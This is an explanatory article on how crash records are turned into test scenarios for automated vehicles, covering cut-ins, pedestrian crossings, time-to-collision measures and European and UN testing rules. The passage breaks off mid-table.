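# Testing Automated Vehicles with Cut-in and Cyclist Scenarios Drawn from Real Crashes

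## Why automated vehicles are tested in scenarios

Scenario-based testing is a way of judging how a vehicle copes with traffic. Engineers describe a short encounter between road users, stage it on a closed track or in a computer simulation, and record whether the car they are assessing (the vehicle under test) avoids a collision. Consumer organisations use such tests to rate cars, and regulators use them when deciding whether a manufacturer may sell a vehicle.

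In a cut-in, another road user moves from the adjacent lane into the lane of the vehicle under test, close ahead of it. A test of this scenario can start with a crash in which a car doing 72 km/h on a motorway changes lane 20 m in front of a car doing 108 km/h, and the faster car hits it. A police officer records the place, the vehicles and who changed lane. If the crash is in a sample that specialists investigate individually, they measure the marks and damage to reconstruct the speeds and paths just before impact. Researchers compare it with other crashes of the same type to find the speeds and gaps that recur, and a test organisation chooses a few of those values. Some years later, a laboratory moves a soft dummy car, called the target, across a lane marking on a test track, 20 m ahead of a new model, and measures how the new model responds.

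### Driver assistance and automated driving

Scenario tests are used for both driver assistance systems and automated driving systems (ADS). Driver assistance systems brake, steer or warn while a human driver remains responsible. Examples are adaptive cruise control (ACC), which holds a set speed and a distance to the vehicle ahead with moderate braking, and automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes hard when a collision is imminent. An ADS does the whole driving task within stated conditions, such as certain roads or weather, without moment-to-moment human supervision.

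*UN Regulation No 171* (2024) legally separates driver assistance from automated driving. It comes from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), where governments agree on common vehicle rules, and covers cars that steer and control their speed together under a driver's supervision. Such a system never takes over responsibility from the driver, and only an automated driving system (ADS) may let the driver disengage. The regulation also requires manufacturers to monitor whether the driver's hands are on the wheel or eyes are on the road. If the driver ignores the warnings, the car must stop itself. UNECE acknowledges that this monitoring cannot directly detect a driver who is looking at the road but thinking about something else. It expects the problem to grow as the systems improve, because people supervise a reliable system less.

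When a driver assistance system misses a cut-in, the driver is expected to step in. If adaptive cruise control (ACC) brakes late, for example, the driver can still brake. Testers can therefore reasonably focus on how much the system helps in a known type of danger. When an automated driving system (ADS) misses the same cut-in, no driver is watching the road, so the test has to cover everything a driver would have done.

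Automated vehicles need to be tested on more than emergency braking. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) points out that an automated vehicle can create danger as well as fail to escape it. It may linger in another driver's blind spot and so lead that driver to cut in, or brake so hard for a cut-in that the car behind hits it. The paper also cites research in which over 90% of automated-vehicle crashes happened with no unusual road conditions and no dangerous behaviour beforehand, which suggests that testing only emergencies would miss much of what goes wrong. European law reflects some of this. The European Commission's rules for approving fully automated vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), include tests of junctions, lane changes and parking, and a check that the vehicle does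 not brake violently for a manhole lid or a small branch.

### Why driving many miles is not enough

In *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018) observe that manufacturers have long tested driver assistance by driving many kilometres on test grounds and public roads, but they consider this approach uneconomic for higher levels of automation.

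Testing automated vehicles on public roads is slow because crashes are rare, and serious ones very rare. Liu and colleagues put the average human driver at about three crashes per million miles. For deaths, the European Commission offers an indicative target of one in ten million hours of operation. A single vehicle driving nonstop would need about 1,140 years to accumulate that many hours. A fleet of a thousand would need a little over one year, but at the target rate engineers would expect only one death in that time, which is hardly enough to tell a safe system from one twice as dangerous. By most estimates, a proper comparison takes billions of miles. Meanwhile, the manufacturer will have changed the software, and it is unclear how far miles driven on the old version count for the new one. Road testing also means letting a dangerous vehicle hurt people in order to find out that it is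 dangerous.

Engineers can stage a dangerous encounter instead of waiting for one to happen on the road. They can do this as often as they like, before the car goes on sale, and repeat the same test on a competitor's model or next year's software. A vehicle that avoids ten staged cut-ins out of ten has shown that it can handle that cut-in, but engineers don't learn from this how often it would meet one on the road or how it drives the rest of the time.

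For this reason, Liu and colleagues consider fixed scenarios insufficient on their own and combine two tests. One consists of 14 staged scenarios that together represent 71.5% of the crashes in the urban conditions they studied. The other puts the vehicle in simulated traffic where dangerous encounters are more frequent than in real life, then corrects for this statistically to estimate a crash rate. They tried both on Autoware.Universe, a freely available driving program. It failed at least six of the 14 scenarios, and its estimated crash rate was about 1,000 times that of an average human driver. The scenarios showed the developers which faults to look for, and the crash rate measured how far the program was from being fit for the road.

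A further objection to any fixed list of scenarios is that roads produce endless variations, so a vehicle could handle every listed scenario safely and still be unsafe in others. *Automated road transport safety demonstration* (2024), from DGITM, the French transport ministry's transport directorate, accepts that a safe response to every listed scenario does not demonstrate safety. If it did, the regulator would become responsible for having chosen the right list, whereas European rules make the manufacturer responsible for considering every situation it could reasonably foresee. On this view, the list serves as a check on the manufacturer's diligence, because a manufacturer that has overlooked a listed scenario its vehicle will plainly meet has probably overlooked others. This modest role is probably the right one for a list of scenarios.

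### The cut-in at three levels of detail

The word "scenario" can mean a description in words, a range of values for each parameter, or one exact value for each. Menzel and colleagues separated these meanings because experts discussing hazards want ordinary language, while tests in a simulator or on a track require numbers. Their terms have become standard.

A functional scenario describes an encounter in words. *Formalizing scenarios for safety testing* (Hungar, 2018) describes the cut-in as a sequence of events: a car approaches in the left lane, overtakes the vehicle under test, and changes to the right lane in front of it. This description doesn't specify speeds or distances, so it covers both gentle merges and near misses.

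A logical scenario replaces the verbal description with measurable quantities and gives each a range. For a motorway cut-in, the vehicle under test might travel at 80 to 130 km/h, the other car might be 10 to 60 km/h slower, and the gap might be 5 to 50 m. Engineers can also specify how likely each value is and how the values must relate, for instance that an overtaking car must be faster than the car it overtakes. They must judge how many quantities to include. Liu and colleagues used only two for the cut-in, the difference in speed and the distance between the vehicles, and took the distribution of both from 11,701 cut-ins in recorded traffic. To do this, they assumed that the other car changes lane at constant speed along a fixed curve, which real drivers may not do.

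A concrete scenario gives every quantity a single value, such as speeds of 108 km/h and 72 km/h, a distance of 20 m, and fixed values for the shape of the lane change and the width of the lane. ASAM's *Scenario abstraction*, part of an industry standard for writing scenarios, classifies a scenario as logical if even one of its values is missing. Only a concrete scenario can be run on a track, and it becomes a test case once someone adds the behaviour they expect from the vehicle.

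Most of the difficulty lies in going from logical scenarios to concrete ones. Any continuous range contains infinitely many concrete scenarios, and even coarse steps produce many combinations. Six speed differences, ten gaps, three speeds of sideways movement and three types of target make 540 runs, without repeating any or varying the weather. Testers therefore run only a sample, usually favouring the edges of the ranges. Menzel and colleagues note that the systematic method they describe for picking values gives no way to decide when coverage is good enough.

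### Time to collision

Speed difference and gap combine into the most widely used measure of how urgent an encounter is. Time to collision (TTC) is the number of seconds left before impact if both road users keep their present speeds. For two vehicles in the same lane, it is the gap divided by the closing speed:

TTC = gap ÷ closing speed

In the crash described at the start, the gap was 20 m and the faster car was closing at 10 m/s, so the time to collision (TTC) was 2 s. TTC does not apply if the gap is steady or growing, because the cars are not on course to collide. For a cyclist crossing the road, the European Commission calculates TTC by dividing the car's distance from the cyclist's line of travel by the car's speed.

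Time to collision (TTC) is a convenient but incomplete measure. A driver closing at 10 m/s on a car 20 m ahead has a TTC of 2 s and can avoid a collision by braking steadily at 2.5 m/s², if the braking begins at once. With a closing speed of 20 m/s and a gap of 40 m, the TTC is also 2 s, but the driver must brake at 5 m/s². In the first case, one second of inattention uses up half the gap and also doubles the required braking to 5 m/s². A TTC therefore needs to be reported with the closing speed and the moment it applies to, because it changes throughout the manoeuvre.

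In one of the cut-in tests in Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026), the vehicle under test drives at 120 km/h and the target, at 70 km/h, moves 3.5 m sideways over 60 m of road. When the target completes its lane change, the time to collision (TTC) is 1.5 s, which corresponds to a gap of about 21 m.

### Who sets the tests

Euro NCAP, the European New Car Assessment Programme, is a voluntary rating programme that gives cars scores buyers can compare. In the cut-in just described, the car earns full credit if ACC alone avoids the collision, and half credit if ACC reduces the impact speed by more than 15 km/h before AEB activates. Braking harder than about 5 m/s² does not count as ACC. Every car must face the same situation for the comparison to be fair, so the programme has to repeat its tests within exact parameters, as a report in Auto Express explains. The drawback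 is that manufacturers know those parameters in advance.

Safety ratings reward good performance but do not prohibit poor performance. In *Euro NCAP* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety organisation, praises the programme's 2026 overhaul but maintains that voluntary ratings cannot replace legislation.

Legislation works through type approval, in which a public authority certifies that a vehicle model meets the legal requirements. For an ADS in the European Union, the authority or a laboratory acting for it must carry out or witness a minimum set of tests, and may not rely on simulation alone. The authority also chooses the combinations of speed, target and offset, so the manufacturer cannot prepare for one exact cut-in. Under the 2022 text, which the European Commission has since amended, an ADS closing at 30 km/h on a vehicle that cuts in must avoid it if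 the TTC is above 0.94 s, provided the other vehicle was visible for long enough beforehand and the passengers are seated and belted. This TTC is measured when the other vehicle is 30 cm into the lane, which is earlier than in Euro NCAP's tests, so the two figures are not directly comparable. For pedestrians and cyclists crossing the road, the European Commission lets authorities use Euro NCAP's scenarios as guidance.

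On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle-standards forum approved the first global regulations for automated driving systems (ADS), according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). An ADS must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, and its manufacturer must support that with simulation, track tests and trials on real roads, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The version for countries that use type approval is not yet in force. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives those countries six months to object, and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do.

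These rules rely less on pass marks than the European ones do. In the meeting notes on GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group explained that they depend more on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring after sale, and a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. A staged cut-in is therefore one piece of evidence among several, and someone has to decide how much weight to give it.

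How much weight a scenario test result deserves depends on whether the scenarios are the right ones, whether laboratories run them faithfully, and whether the results carry over to the road. A result from the cut-in at 20 m deserves little weight if real drivers seldom cut in at such gaps and speeds, or if a car's sensors respond to the dummy differently than to a real vehicle. It deserves even less if models that pass the test crash as often as models that fail it.

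## How crash records become test scenarios

To turn crash records into test scenarios, researchers choose the records, classify the crashes by how the road users moved before impact, and weight each type by how often it happens and how badly it injures people. They then group similar crashes, identify the typical speeds and distances in each group, and pick a few cases to stage. Each step discards crashes or details, which the final tests then cannot cover.

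### Choosing the records

National statistics are the most complete source. Police across the European Union record crashes that injure someone, and an EU database called CARE combines these records. However, police forms often omit how the vehicles were moving. Bálint, Labenski and colleagues (2021) had this problem in *Use case definitions and initial safety-critical scenarios*, when they studied 2,085 people who died in 2018 in fairly modern cars that collided with other cars or with lorries. Head-on collisions between cars accounted for 11.1% of these deaths when the researchers counted every record, but 25.0% when they counted only records with a known crash type. This implies that police had recorded the type in only about 44% of cases.

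In-depth databases contain those movements because specialists reconstruct each crash. The German In-Depth Accident Study (GIDAS) samples only crashes that injure someone, in a few parts of Germany. The sample contains so few deaths that Bálint and colleagues analysed people killed and people seriously injured as one group.

Video can show things that are hard to reconstruct afterwards, such as a van that blocked a driver's view for two seconds. The US Crash Investigation Sampling System (CISS) has a field for blocked views, but investigators rarely fill it in, according to *Public Crash Video Evidence for Adapting Euro NCAP Intersection Scenarios* (Czarnecki, 2026). Speeds are often missing too, and the agency that runs CISS removes details such as red-light running for privacy reasons. Czarnecki instead used clips from ViralHog, a website where people post videos, many of them from dashboard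 cameras, but nobody knows how the crashes people post differ from the rest. None of the 100 intersection crashes in Czarnecki's sample had a reported death. Eight happened at night, and five in rain or wintry weather.

No source covers crashes that nobody reports. If a reversing car knocks a pedestrian over at walking pace and both people go home, the crash appears in neither the police statistics nor GIDAS. Researchers can correct a sample only to match a known total, usually the police count, so the correction doesn't account for unreported crashes. Insurance claims probably capture some of them, because a driver can make a claim without calling the police. Near-crashes, where a driver avoids a collision at the last moment, are also missing, so some researchers add recordings of them.

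Researchers also discard records on purpose. *Development of freeway-based test scenarios for applying new car assessment program* (Ko, Park and colleagues, 2022) started with 10,364 police records of crashes on Korean freeways. Removing crashes on ramps and at tollgates left 8,225, and removing those caused by drunk drivers left 6,951. The second filter is questionable because, although an automated vehicle will not be drunk, a drunk driver can still swerve into its lane.

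### Classifying crashes by movement

Researchers classify crashes by how the road users moved before impact because the damage does not show this. A car with a crushed front may have hit a queue of traffic or a vehicle that had just cut in, and avoiding these crashes requires different responses.

Park, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Scenario-Mining for Level 4 Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment from Real Accident Situations*, extracted the movements from police officers' written descriptions. They began with 223,552 Korean crash records from 2014 and used the coordinates in each record to select those on large urban roads: 2,824 on stretches between intersections and 4,166 at intersections. Software then reduced each description to its nouns, merged synonyms, and scored every word with a standard formula called TF-IDF:

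score = times the word appears in a report × log(number of reports ÷ number of reports containing the word)

A word scores highly if it appears often in some reports and not at all in most. A word that appears in every report scores zero, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. The team removed place names and car models, which left 15 terms for each type of road, such as "lane-change", "U-turn" and "crossing". They treated the victim's car as the vehicle under test and the other road user as the target. They combined the terms into 16 functional scenarios for road sections and 38 for intersections.

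Park and colleagues checked their scenarios by counting how many of the original crashes fitted one. The 16 road-section scenarios covered 43.69% of crashes, and the 38 intersection scenarios covered 27.63%. Cut-ins were by far the most common type on road sections. Another car changed lanes into the victim's path in 22.70% of crashes, and did so suddenly in a further 2.48%.

More than half of the crashes on road sections, and nearly three quarters of those at intersections, fitted no scenario, although Park and colleagues regard the shares that did fit as validation. Some scenarios also fitted no crash. For example, the team combined terms that are each common into a scenario where another car changes lane into the path of a victim turning right at an intersection, but none of the crashes happened that way.

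Police descriptions rarely include speeds or collision angles, so they yield only functional scenarios. Ko and colleagues obtained speeds and time to collision (TTC) from insurers' dashboard-camera footage. They also asked experts to help identify dangerous situations, and ranked the resulting scenarios with the analytic hierarchy process, in which people compare options two at a time. Such a ranking partly reflects what the experts consider dangerous, which may differ from the crash counts.

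### Weighting by frequency and severity

The Swedish research project VERDAS used crash data to propose more realistic pedestrian tests to Euro NCAP. Petersson, Ryrberg and colleagues explained how the tests were derived in *From Data to Road Safety Advancing Car-to-Pedestrian AEB Test Scenarios* (2026). They combined GIDAS with Swedish insurance claims and a Swedish database of road deaths, and sorted car-to-pedestrian crashes by how the car and pedestrian were moving. The main categories were straight crossing paths (the car drives straight ahead and the pedestrian walks across its path), turning cars, reversing cars, and pedestrians walking along the road.

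| Movement before impact | GIDAS, raw: crashes | GIDAS, weighted: crashes | GIDAS, weighted: deaths | Swedish claims: crashes | Swedish claims: deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight crossing paths | 69% | 52% | 63% | 53% | 68% |
| Car turning | 16% | 16% | 6% | 12% | 5% |
| Along the road | 2% | 3% | 3% | 8% | 8% |
| Car reversing | 7% | 17% | 3% | 16% | 8% |
| Other or unknown | 7% | 12% | 25% | 12% | 12% |

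Petersson and colleagues report that straight crossing paths account for 52–69% of crashes and 63–82% of deaths. The upper figure in each range comes from the raw GIDAS sample. After weighting, the German share of crashes is 52%, close to the 53% in the Swedish claims. The width of the crash range therefore comes more from how GIDAS samples crashes than from differences between the two countries.

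Weighting corrects a sample that contains too many crashes of one type. In its simplest form, the weight is a type's share of all police-reported crashes divided by its share of the sample. Weighting lowers the share of straight crossing-path crashes from 69% to 52%, implying an average weight of about 0.75, and raises the share of reversing crashes from 7% to 17%, implying a weight of about 2.4. One reversing crash in GIDAS then counts for roughly as much as three crossing crashes.

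Researchers can also weight crashes by severity, which changes the share of each crash type again. In the weighted German data, reversing cars cause 17% of crashes but only 3% of deaths, and turning cars cause 16% of crashes but 6% of deaths, probably because these cars are moving more slowly. Bálint and colleagues found that cars turning left into a pedestrian's path were commonly travelling at 10–28 km/h, compared with 30–50 km/h for cars driving straight towards a pedestrian who crossed from the left in clear view.

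In the same German data, the order of the crossing scenarios changes with injury severity. Among all injured pedestrians, the second most common case was a pedestrian who emerged from the right behind an obstruction (17.1%), ahead of one who crossed from the left in clear view (15.3%). Among those killed or seriously injured, the crossing from the left was more common (19.5%, against 18.7% for the obstructed crossing). A programme with room for only two tests would choose differently depending on whether it counted all injured pedestrians or only those killed or seriously injured.

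### Grouping similar crashes

Once researchers have picked a type of crash, they must describe a typical example. The simplest method is to take the most common value of each feature, but this can produce a crash that hardly ever happens. Suppose, for illustration, that a city recorded 100 crashes in which a car hit a pedestrian:

| Light | View of the pedestrian | Place | Crashes | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
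| Day | Blocked | Between junctions | 35 | 3 |
| Night | Clear | Between junctions | 30 | 6 |
| Day | Clear | At a junction | 30 | 1 |
| Day | Clear | Between junctions | 5 | 0 |

Seventy crashes happened by day, 65 with a clear view, and 70 between junctions. These are the most common values, but only five crashes combined all three (last row), and nobody died in them. A test of that combination would also be easier than tests of the ones that matter, because a camera works best in daylight with an unobstructed view.

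The table also shows how severity affects which scenario the city should test first. By number of crashes it is the blocked view, but by number of deaths it is the crash at night, which accounts for 30% of crashes and 60% of deaths. If a scenario's score is its number of crashes plus *w* points for each death, the night crash moves ahead once *w* exceeds about 1.7. Few people would give a death less weight than that, so the city should test the night crash first if the difference in deaths is reliable. However, a difference of three deaths could be chance, and two more years of records might reverse it.

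Clustering algorithms group crashes that are similar across all their features, which avoids producing a rare combination of features. Czarnecki describes a US study that sorted intersection crashes from CISS into 44 clusters, and a Chinese study that applied the k-medoids method to collisions with electric two-wheelers. K-medoids represents each cluster by the real crash that is most similar to the others in it.

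Zhou (2025), in *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios*, used the simpler method on real data. The source was the China In-depth Mobility Safety Study – Traffic Accident database (CIMSS-TA), which includes video of its crashes. Zhou selected 143 crashes between two passenger cars, from 2017 to 2023, and found that rear-end crashes were the most common type. The test scenario then took the most common value for each feature of the surroundings:

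| Feature | Value in the scenario | Share of the 143 crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Road | Straight | 52% |
| Lanes | Six or more | 34% |
| Surface | Dry | 69% |
| Traffic signals | None | 76% |
| Blocked view | No | 78% |
| Light | Daytime | 72% |
| Weather | Clear | 66% |

Zhou departed from the rule once, using a six-lane road although four-lane roads were more common (47%), and gave no reason. If the seven features were independent, 3.4% of the crashes, or about five of the 143, would combine all seven values. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because dry roads and clear weather tend to occur together. The percentages also cover all 143 crashes, including those at intersections, whereas the scenario is a rear-end crash on a straight road. Zhou did not report how many of the rear-end crashes matched the scenario.

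### Reading off speeds and distances

To turn this description into a logical scenario, Zhou estimated speeds from video by counting the frames a car needed to pass between two points a known distance apart:

speed = distance × frames per second ÷ number of frames

If a car covers 10 m in 18 frames of video recorded at 30 frames per second, its speed is 16.7 m/s, or 60 km/h. Counting one frame too few would give 17.6 m/s, an error of about 6%.

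In the resulting scenario, the rear car, the vehicle under test, travels at 9–16.5 m/s and the car ahead at 5.5–15.5 m/s. They are 13.5–32.5 m apart, and the car ahead brakes at 0.05–1.85 m/s². Zhou obtained these ranges by removing values "beyond the upper and lower quartiles". Taken literally, this keeps only the middle half of the crashes for each quantity and drops the fastest cars and the hardest braking. The European Commission's rules for automated vehicles, by contrast, include a car ahead that brakes at up to 6 m/s².

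Zhou divided the ranges into small steps, which gave 60,480 concrete scenarios. Many of them combine values that probably never occurred together, such as a slow rear car and a faster car ahead that hardly brakes. Zhou ran a random sample of 11,000 in simulation, with Baidu's Apollo driving program controlling the rear car. Only 4.4% ended in a crash, and 81% were harmless by Zhou's measure (a version of TTC never fell to 2 s), so starting from crash data did not make most of the tests demanding. A search algorithm that favoured combinations close to those already found to be dangerous raised the share of crashes to 23%.

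Petersson and colleagues used reconstructions of 471 German pedestrian crashes with straight crossing paths. One second before impact, the cars averaged 37 km/h when the pedestrian came from the right and 43 km/h from the left, with a standard deviation of 14–16 km/h. If the speeds followed a bell curve, about one in six cars in the second group was going faster than 59 km/h, so a test at the average speed would leave out many severe crashes.

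Traffic cameras recorded much lower speeds than the crash reconstructions. At a crossing in Norway with a limit of 50 km/h, cars averaged 24 km/h two seconds before the crossing, and at one in Stockholm with a limit of 30 km/h they averaged 16 km/h. The researchers attribute the difference to the cameras measuring all traffic, while the reconstructions covered only cars that crashed. Test speeds should therefore come from crashes. The cameras were more useful for showing how people walk. Pedestrians in Stockholm sped up just before stepping into the road, unlike the target in a typical test, and many in Norway took a diagonal short cut.

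Researchers can sometimes fill gaps in crash records with data from other sources. GIDAS records rain only as light, moderate or heavy, so Bálint and colleagues matched its crashes with readings from German weather stations. "Light" rain had a median of 0.42 mm per hour and "heavy" rain 1.2 mm per hour. Testers can reproduce these amounts in a laboratory without having to guess what an investigator meant by "heavy".

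### Picking the cases to stage

The VERDAS researchers wanted to add details of real streets to Euro NCAP's existing crossing tests, because those tests take place on an empty track. To find out which details to add, they examined 140 crashes from six sources one by one, using photographs, maps and witness statements. Street furniture or other clutter was present in 124 of the crashes, usually several posts. In 67, something blocked the view of the pedestrian, most often a moving or stopped vehicle.

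The researchers then chose additions that a test track could reproduce consistently. One proposal places a row of four bollards in front of a pedestrian who crosses from the near side. Another places a signpost 7 cm thick on a traffic island, in front of a pedestrian who crosses from the far side. Euro NCAP used the findings when it wrote the conditions for its 2026 robustness layers, which are small changes to a standard test that check whether performance holds. For 2026, it allows only one change at a time.

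Posts stood at almost every crash site, but without a comparison group this does not show that they contribute to crashes, since almost every street where nobody crashes has them too. The stronger argument for including them in test scenarios is that a post might interfere with a car's view of a pedestrian. A track test can check this directly, and the project ran such tests on three systems already on the market. The researchers warn that they did not select the 140 cases at random and that proposals should be based on the wider statistics.

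The need for repeatability also influences which crash details are reproduced on the test track. A signpost is far easier to place identically in a hundred runs than a line of moving cars. Vehicles in traffic were the most common obstruction in these crashes, but Petersson and colleagues point out that Euro NCAP's tests do not cover pedestrians who appear between vehicles or from behind those on the opposite side.

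### European tests and North American roads

Test programmes often borrow scenarios from one another, so a test that suits German roads may be used to rate cars elsewhere. Czarnecki compared 100 crash videos, 96 from the United States and four from Canada, with Euro NCAP's intersection tests. In 41 of the videos, the vehicles were on straight crossing paths, and in 24 of those 41, something blocked the drivers' view of each other.

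Euro NCAP also tests a crossing with a blocked view. Parked cars hide the target until the test vehicle is 21 m from the target's path for a target from the near side, or 24 m for one from the far side. In 12 of the 24 videos, this distance was much shorter, usually because cars were queuing in a turning lane up to the stop line. At 50 km/h, a car covers 21 m in about 1.5 s but 10 m in 0.7 s, so it has far less time to brake at the shorter distance.

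Something blocked the view in nine of the 28 crashes involving a left turn across oncoming traffic, but Euro NCAP tests this turn only with a clear view. The vehicle under test is also always the one turning. Czarnecki suggests also testing vehicles as the oncoming car, which could brake once it becomes clear that the other driver will not yield.

These findings support tighter gaps in the tests, but they do not establish that North American roads are the cause. Czarnecki compared North American videos with a test that Euro NCAP developed from European crash databases, so both the region and the type of record differ. Databases may miss queuing cars. In an older US analysis of police reports, the view was blocked in 3% of red-light crashes and clear in 71%, with the rest unknown, and Czarnecki considers the 3% almost certainly too low. Moving and stopped vehicles were also the most common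 obstruction in the VERDAS cases, most of which came from Germany and Sweden. A sample of European videos from the same website would help separate the effect of region from that of record type.

Regions also differ in other ways, even within Europe. Among crashes with straight crossing paths, 61% in the Swedish insurance data happened at a designated pedestrian crossing, compared with 23% in GIDAS. Daylight crashes made up 48% of the Swedish cases and 72% of the GIDAS cases. Some of this may come from differences in how the two databases define and collect crashes, but a test designer would stage a noticeably different scene depending on which one they used.

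### Crashes an automated vehicle might have

Crash records mostly describe mistakes by human drivers, and an ADS may make different ones. Bálint and colleagues expect automated vehicles to cause fewer crashes through traffic violations, but also to create dangerous situations that do not exist today. Red-light running, for example, featured in 27 of the 41 crossing crashes in the Waterloo videos. An ADS that obeys signals would not run the light itself, but it would still meet drivers who do, so the scenario remains useful as long as the target runs the light.

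*Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (Song, Chitturi and Noyce, 2021) analysed 168 crashes in California between 2015 and 2019 in which the vehicle had been driving itself beforehand. Rear-end crashes made up 62%. The automated vehicle had stopped in 41% of all cases and was slowing down in another 10%, and the most characteristic sequence was a collision shortly after it stopped. The percentages are out of date because these vehicles had human operators on board and current systems are far more capable. The crashes still show that a vehicle can be at risk because of how other drivers respond to it.

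Park and colleagues had excluded this type of crash, in which another vehicle hits the automated one from behind, on the grounds that the automated vehicle could not avoid it. That is reasonable if the test only measures whether a vehicle can avoid someone else's mistake, but less so if the vehicle's own hard or unexpected braking contributed to the crash.

### Scenario lists in approval rules

Regulators use crash data less directly than rating programmes do. The European rules for fully automated vehicles base their minimum set of tests on a core list of about ten traffic scenarios covering common manoeuvres. These include changing lanes, handling junctions, parking, entering and leaving a motorway, passing a toll station, and responding to a pedestrian who may step out or a vehicle ahead that brakes fully. Crash records enter mainly through the further scenarios that the manufacturer must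 generate for the conditions in which its vehicle will operate, drawing on crash data, driving experience and expert analysis.

In a September 2024 document, the French transport directorate DGITM describes how a regulator and a manufacturer could divide this task. The regulator lists broad families of common situations. The manufacturer explains which of them its vehicle will never meet, and determines the most severe cases the vehicle should be able to handle in the others. Testers can then draw concrete scenarios at random within those limits. The idea is that a vehicle that copes with the most severe cut-in will also cope with gentler ones. This is plausible for braking but less so for perception, since a car that drifts slowly across the lane marking may be harder to recognise as a cut-in than one that moves over quickly.

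DGITM drew up its own, much longer lists at a seminar with officials and technical experts on 5 September 2024. They have no regulatory force. One of the seven lists covers the scenarios most common in crash data, and its 30 entries include a cut-in across several lanes and a cut-in with a very large speed difference. The list gives no frequencies, so testers can't use it to decide which cut-in to test first. Some entries, such as driving through a tunnel, are places rather than types of crash.

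The other lists come from sources such as driving tests and the rules of the road, and they cover situations that crash records tend to miss. In one such situation, the automated vehicle brakes for an object that other drivers cannot see. DGITM includes it because of the risk of a secondary crash, in which the vehicle avoids one collision but causes another.

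## The cut-in test and its timing

Euro NCAP, the European Commission and the United Nations all include cut-ins in their rules or tests, and crash records support that choice. In the Korean records that Park and colleagues classified, another car changed lanes into the victim's path in about a quarter of crashes between intersections. More recently, the US road-safety agency, NHTSA (2026), counted 1,437 crashes involving automated light vehicles from 2021 to 2025, which companies are required to report. Two vehicles going the same way sideswiped each other in 20% of these crashes, and one ran into the other from behind in 31%.

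These categories do not show how many crashes were cut-ins. Some sideswipes happen when the automated vehicle changes lane, and some rear-end crashes probably begin with a cut-in. The shares also depend on how often other crashes happen. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a study of 56.7 million driverless miles by Waymo, a robotaxi company, in which the largest reduction compared with human drivers was in crashes between vehicles at intersections. When those crashes become rarer, sideswipes make up more of the total even if their rate stays the same.

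Lane-change crashes are often mild. According to *Lane Change*, a guide from the road-safety charity iRAP, vehicles of similar size usually hit each other at low relative speed, but a crash between a car and a lorry or motorcycle can be very severe. Test organisations have therefore concentrated on the less common cut-ins between vehicles travelling at very different speeds.

### Cut-ins in ordinary traffic

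Lu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Why Studying Cut-ins?*, counted cut-ins in highD, a set of drone recordings of six motorway sites near Cologne from 2017 and 2018. The recordings contain about 12,000 lane changes in more than 45,000 km of driving. They kept the 3,787 in which the same moving vehicle was behind the lane-changer throughout, and counted a lane change as a cut-in if the gap to that vehicle was short when the sideways movement began. A gap limit of 10 m gave 458 cut-ins, and a limit of 30 m gave 1,395. A driver would therefore meet a cut-in within 30 m about every 32 km and one within 10 m about every 100 km.

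At 100 km/h, the wider limit implies about three cut-ins an hour. Drivers in the *CAN Coach* (2021) experiment encountered an average of 2.6 cut-ins in drives of nearly an hour, although the sample was small and the researchers had chosen a remote freeway.

Most cut-ins pose no immediate threat because the car moving over is at least as fast as the one behind it. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) examined 706 cut-ins ahead of Waymo's cars. The median gap was only 7.58 m, but in 91.4% of cases it was not closing when the other car entered the lane. In the 61 cases where it was closing, the median time to collision (TTC) was 10.2 s.

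Results from the German recordings are similar. De Gelder and Op den Camp (2024), in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, found 2,992 cut-ins in highD. In 362 of these, only 12%, the car moving over was at least 5% slower than the car behind and less than two seconds ahead of it. That is roughly one such cut-in per 125 km.

Drivers may also cut in more closely ahead of automated vehicles. In the Waymo recordings, the median gap ahead of human-driven cars was 9.57 m, about 2 m longer than ahead of the automated car, and a difference remained when Alhuraish and colleagues compared cases at similar speeds. They suggest that some drivers exploit the automated car's caution. They also cite the higher relative speed of the cars that cut in ahead of it as evidence, but this is weak support because a faster car opens the gap after it moves over.

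### Why cut-ins are difficult

In a cut-in, adaptive cruise control (ACC) has to recognise that a car in the next lane is about to become the vehicle it must follow. Cars drift a little within their lanes, so a system that brakes at every small movement would often brake unnecessarily, and the car behind might hit the braking car. A system that waits until the other car is fully in the lane avoids this problem but has less time to brake.

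An automated vehicle gets little warning of a cut-in because it cannot see what the other driver intends. The first sign is usually the other car moving sideways, and for the next second or so only part of that car is in the automated vehicle's lane. At very short range, part of it may also be outside the view of forward-facing sensors.

### The quantities that define a cut-in

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, describes a cut-in with five main quantities: the speeds of both vehicles, the gap between them along the road, the sideways distance between them, and the other vehicle's sideways speed. Testers also need to define when the lane change starts and ends. Lu and colleagues set the start when sideways speed begins to build steadily to 0.15 m/s within a second, and the end when it stays at or below 0.1 m/s for a second. The car crosses the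 lane marking between these two points.

A cut-in does not always lead to a rear-end crash. Alms, Couéraud and Wagner (2024), in *Perspectives on an ALKS model in SUMO*, worked out the outcomes by comparing two times. One is how long the other car needs to move sideways into the path of the car behind:

sideways time = sideways distance ÷ sideways speed

The other is how long the faster car needs to drive completely past it:

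passing time = (gap + length of both cars) ÷ closing speed

If the sideways time is longer than the passing time, the other car ends up behind the faster one. If it is shorter than the time the faster car needs to cover just the gap, the other car ends up in front. Between these limits, the cars collide side to side.

For example, suppose the gap is 20 m, the closing speed is 40 km/h, both cars are 5 m long, and their sides are 1.6 m apart. The faster car reaches the other car's rear after 1.8 s and has passed it after 2.7 s. If neither car changes speed, the outcome depends on the sideways speed:

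| Sideways speed | Sideways time | Outcome |
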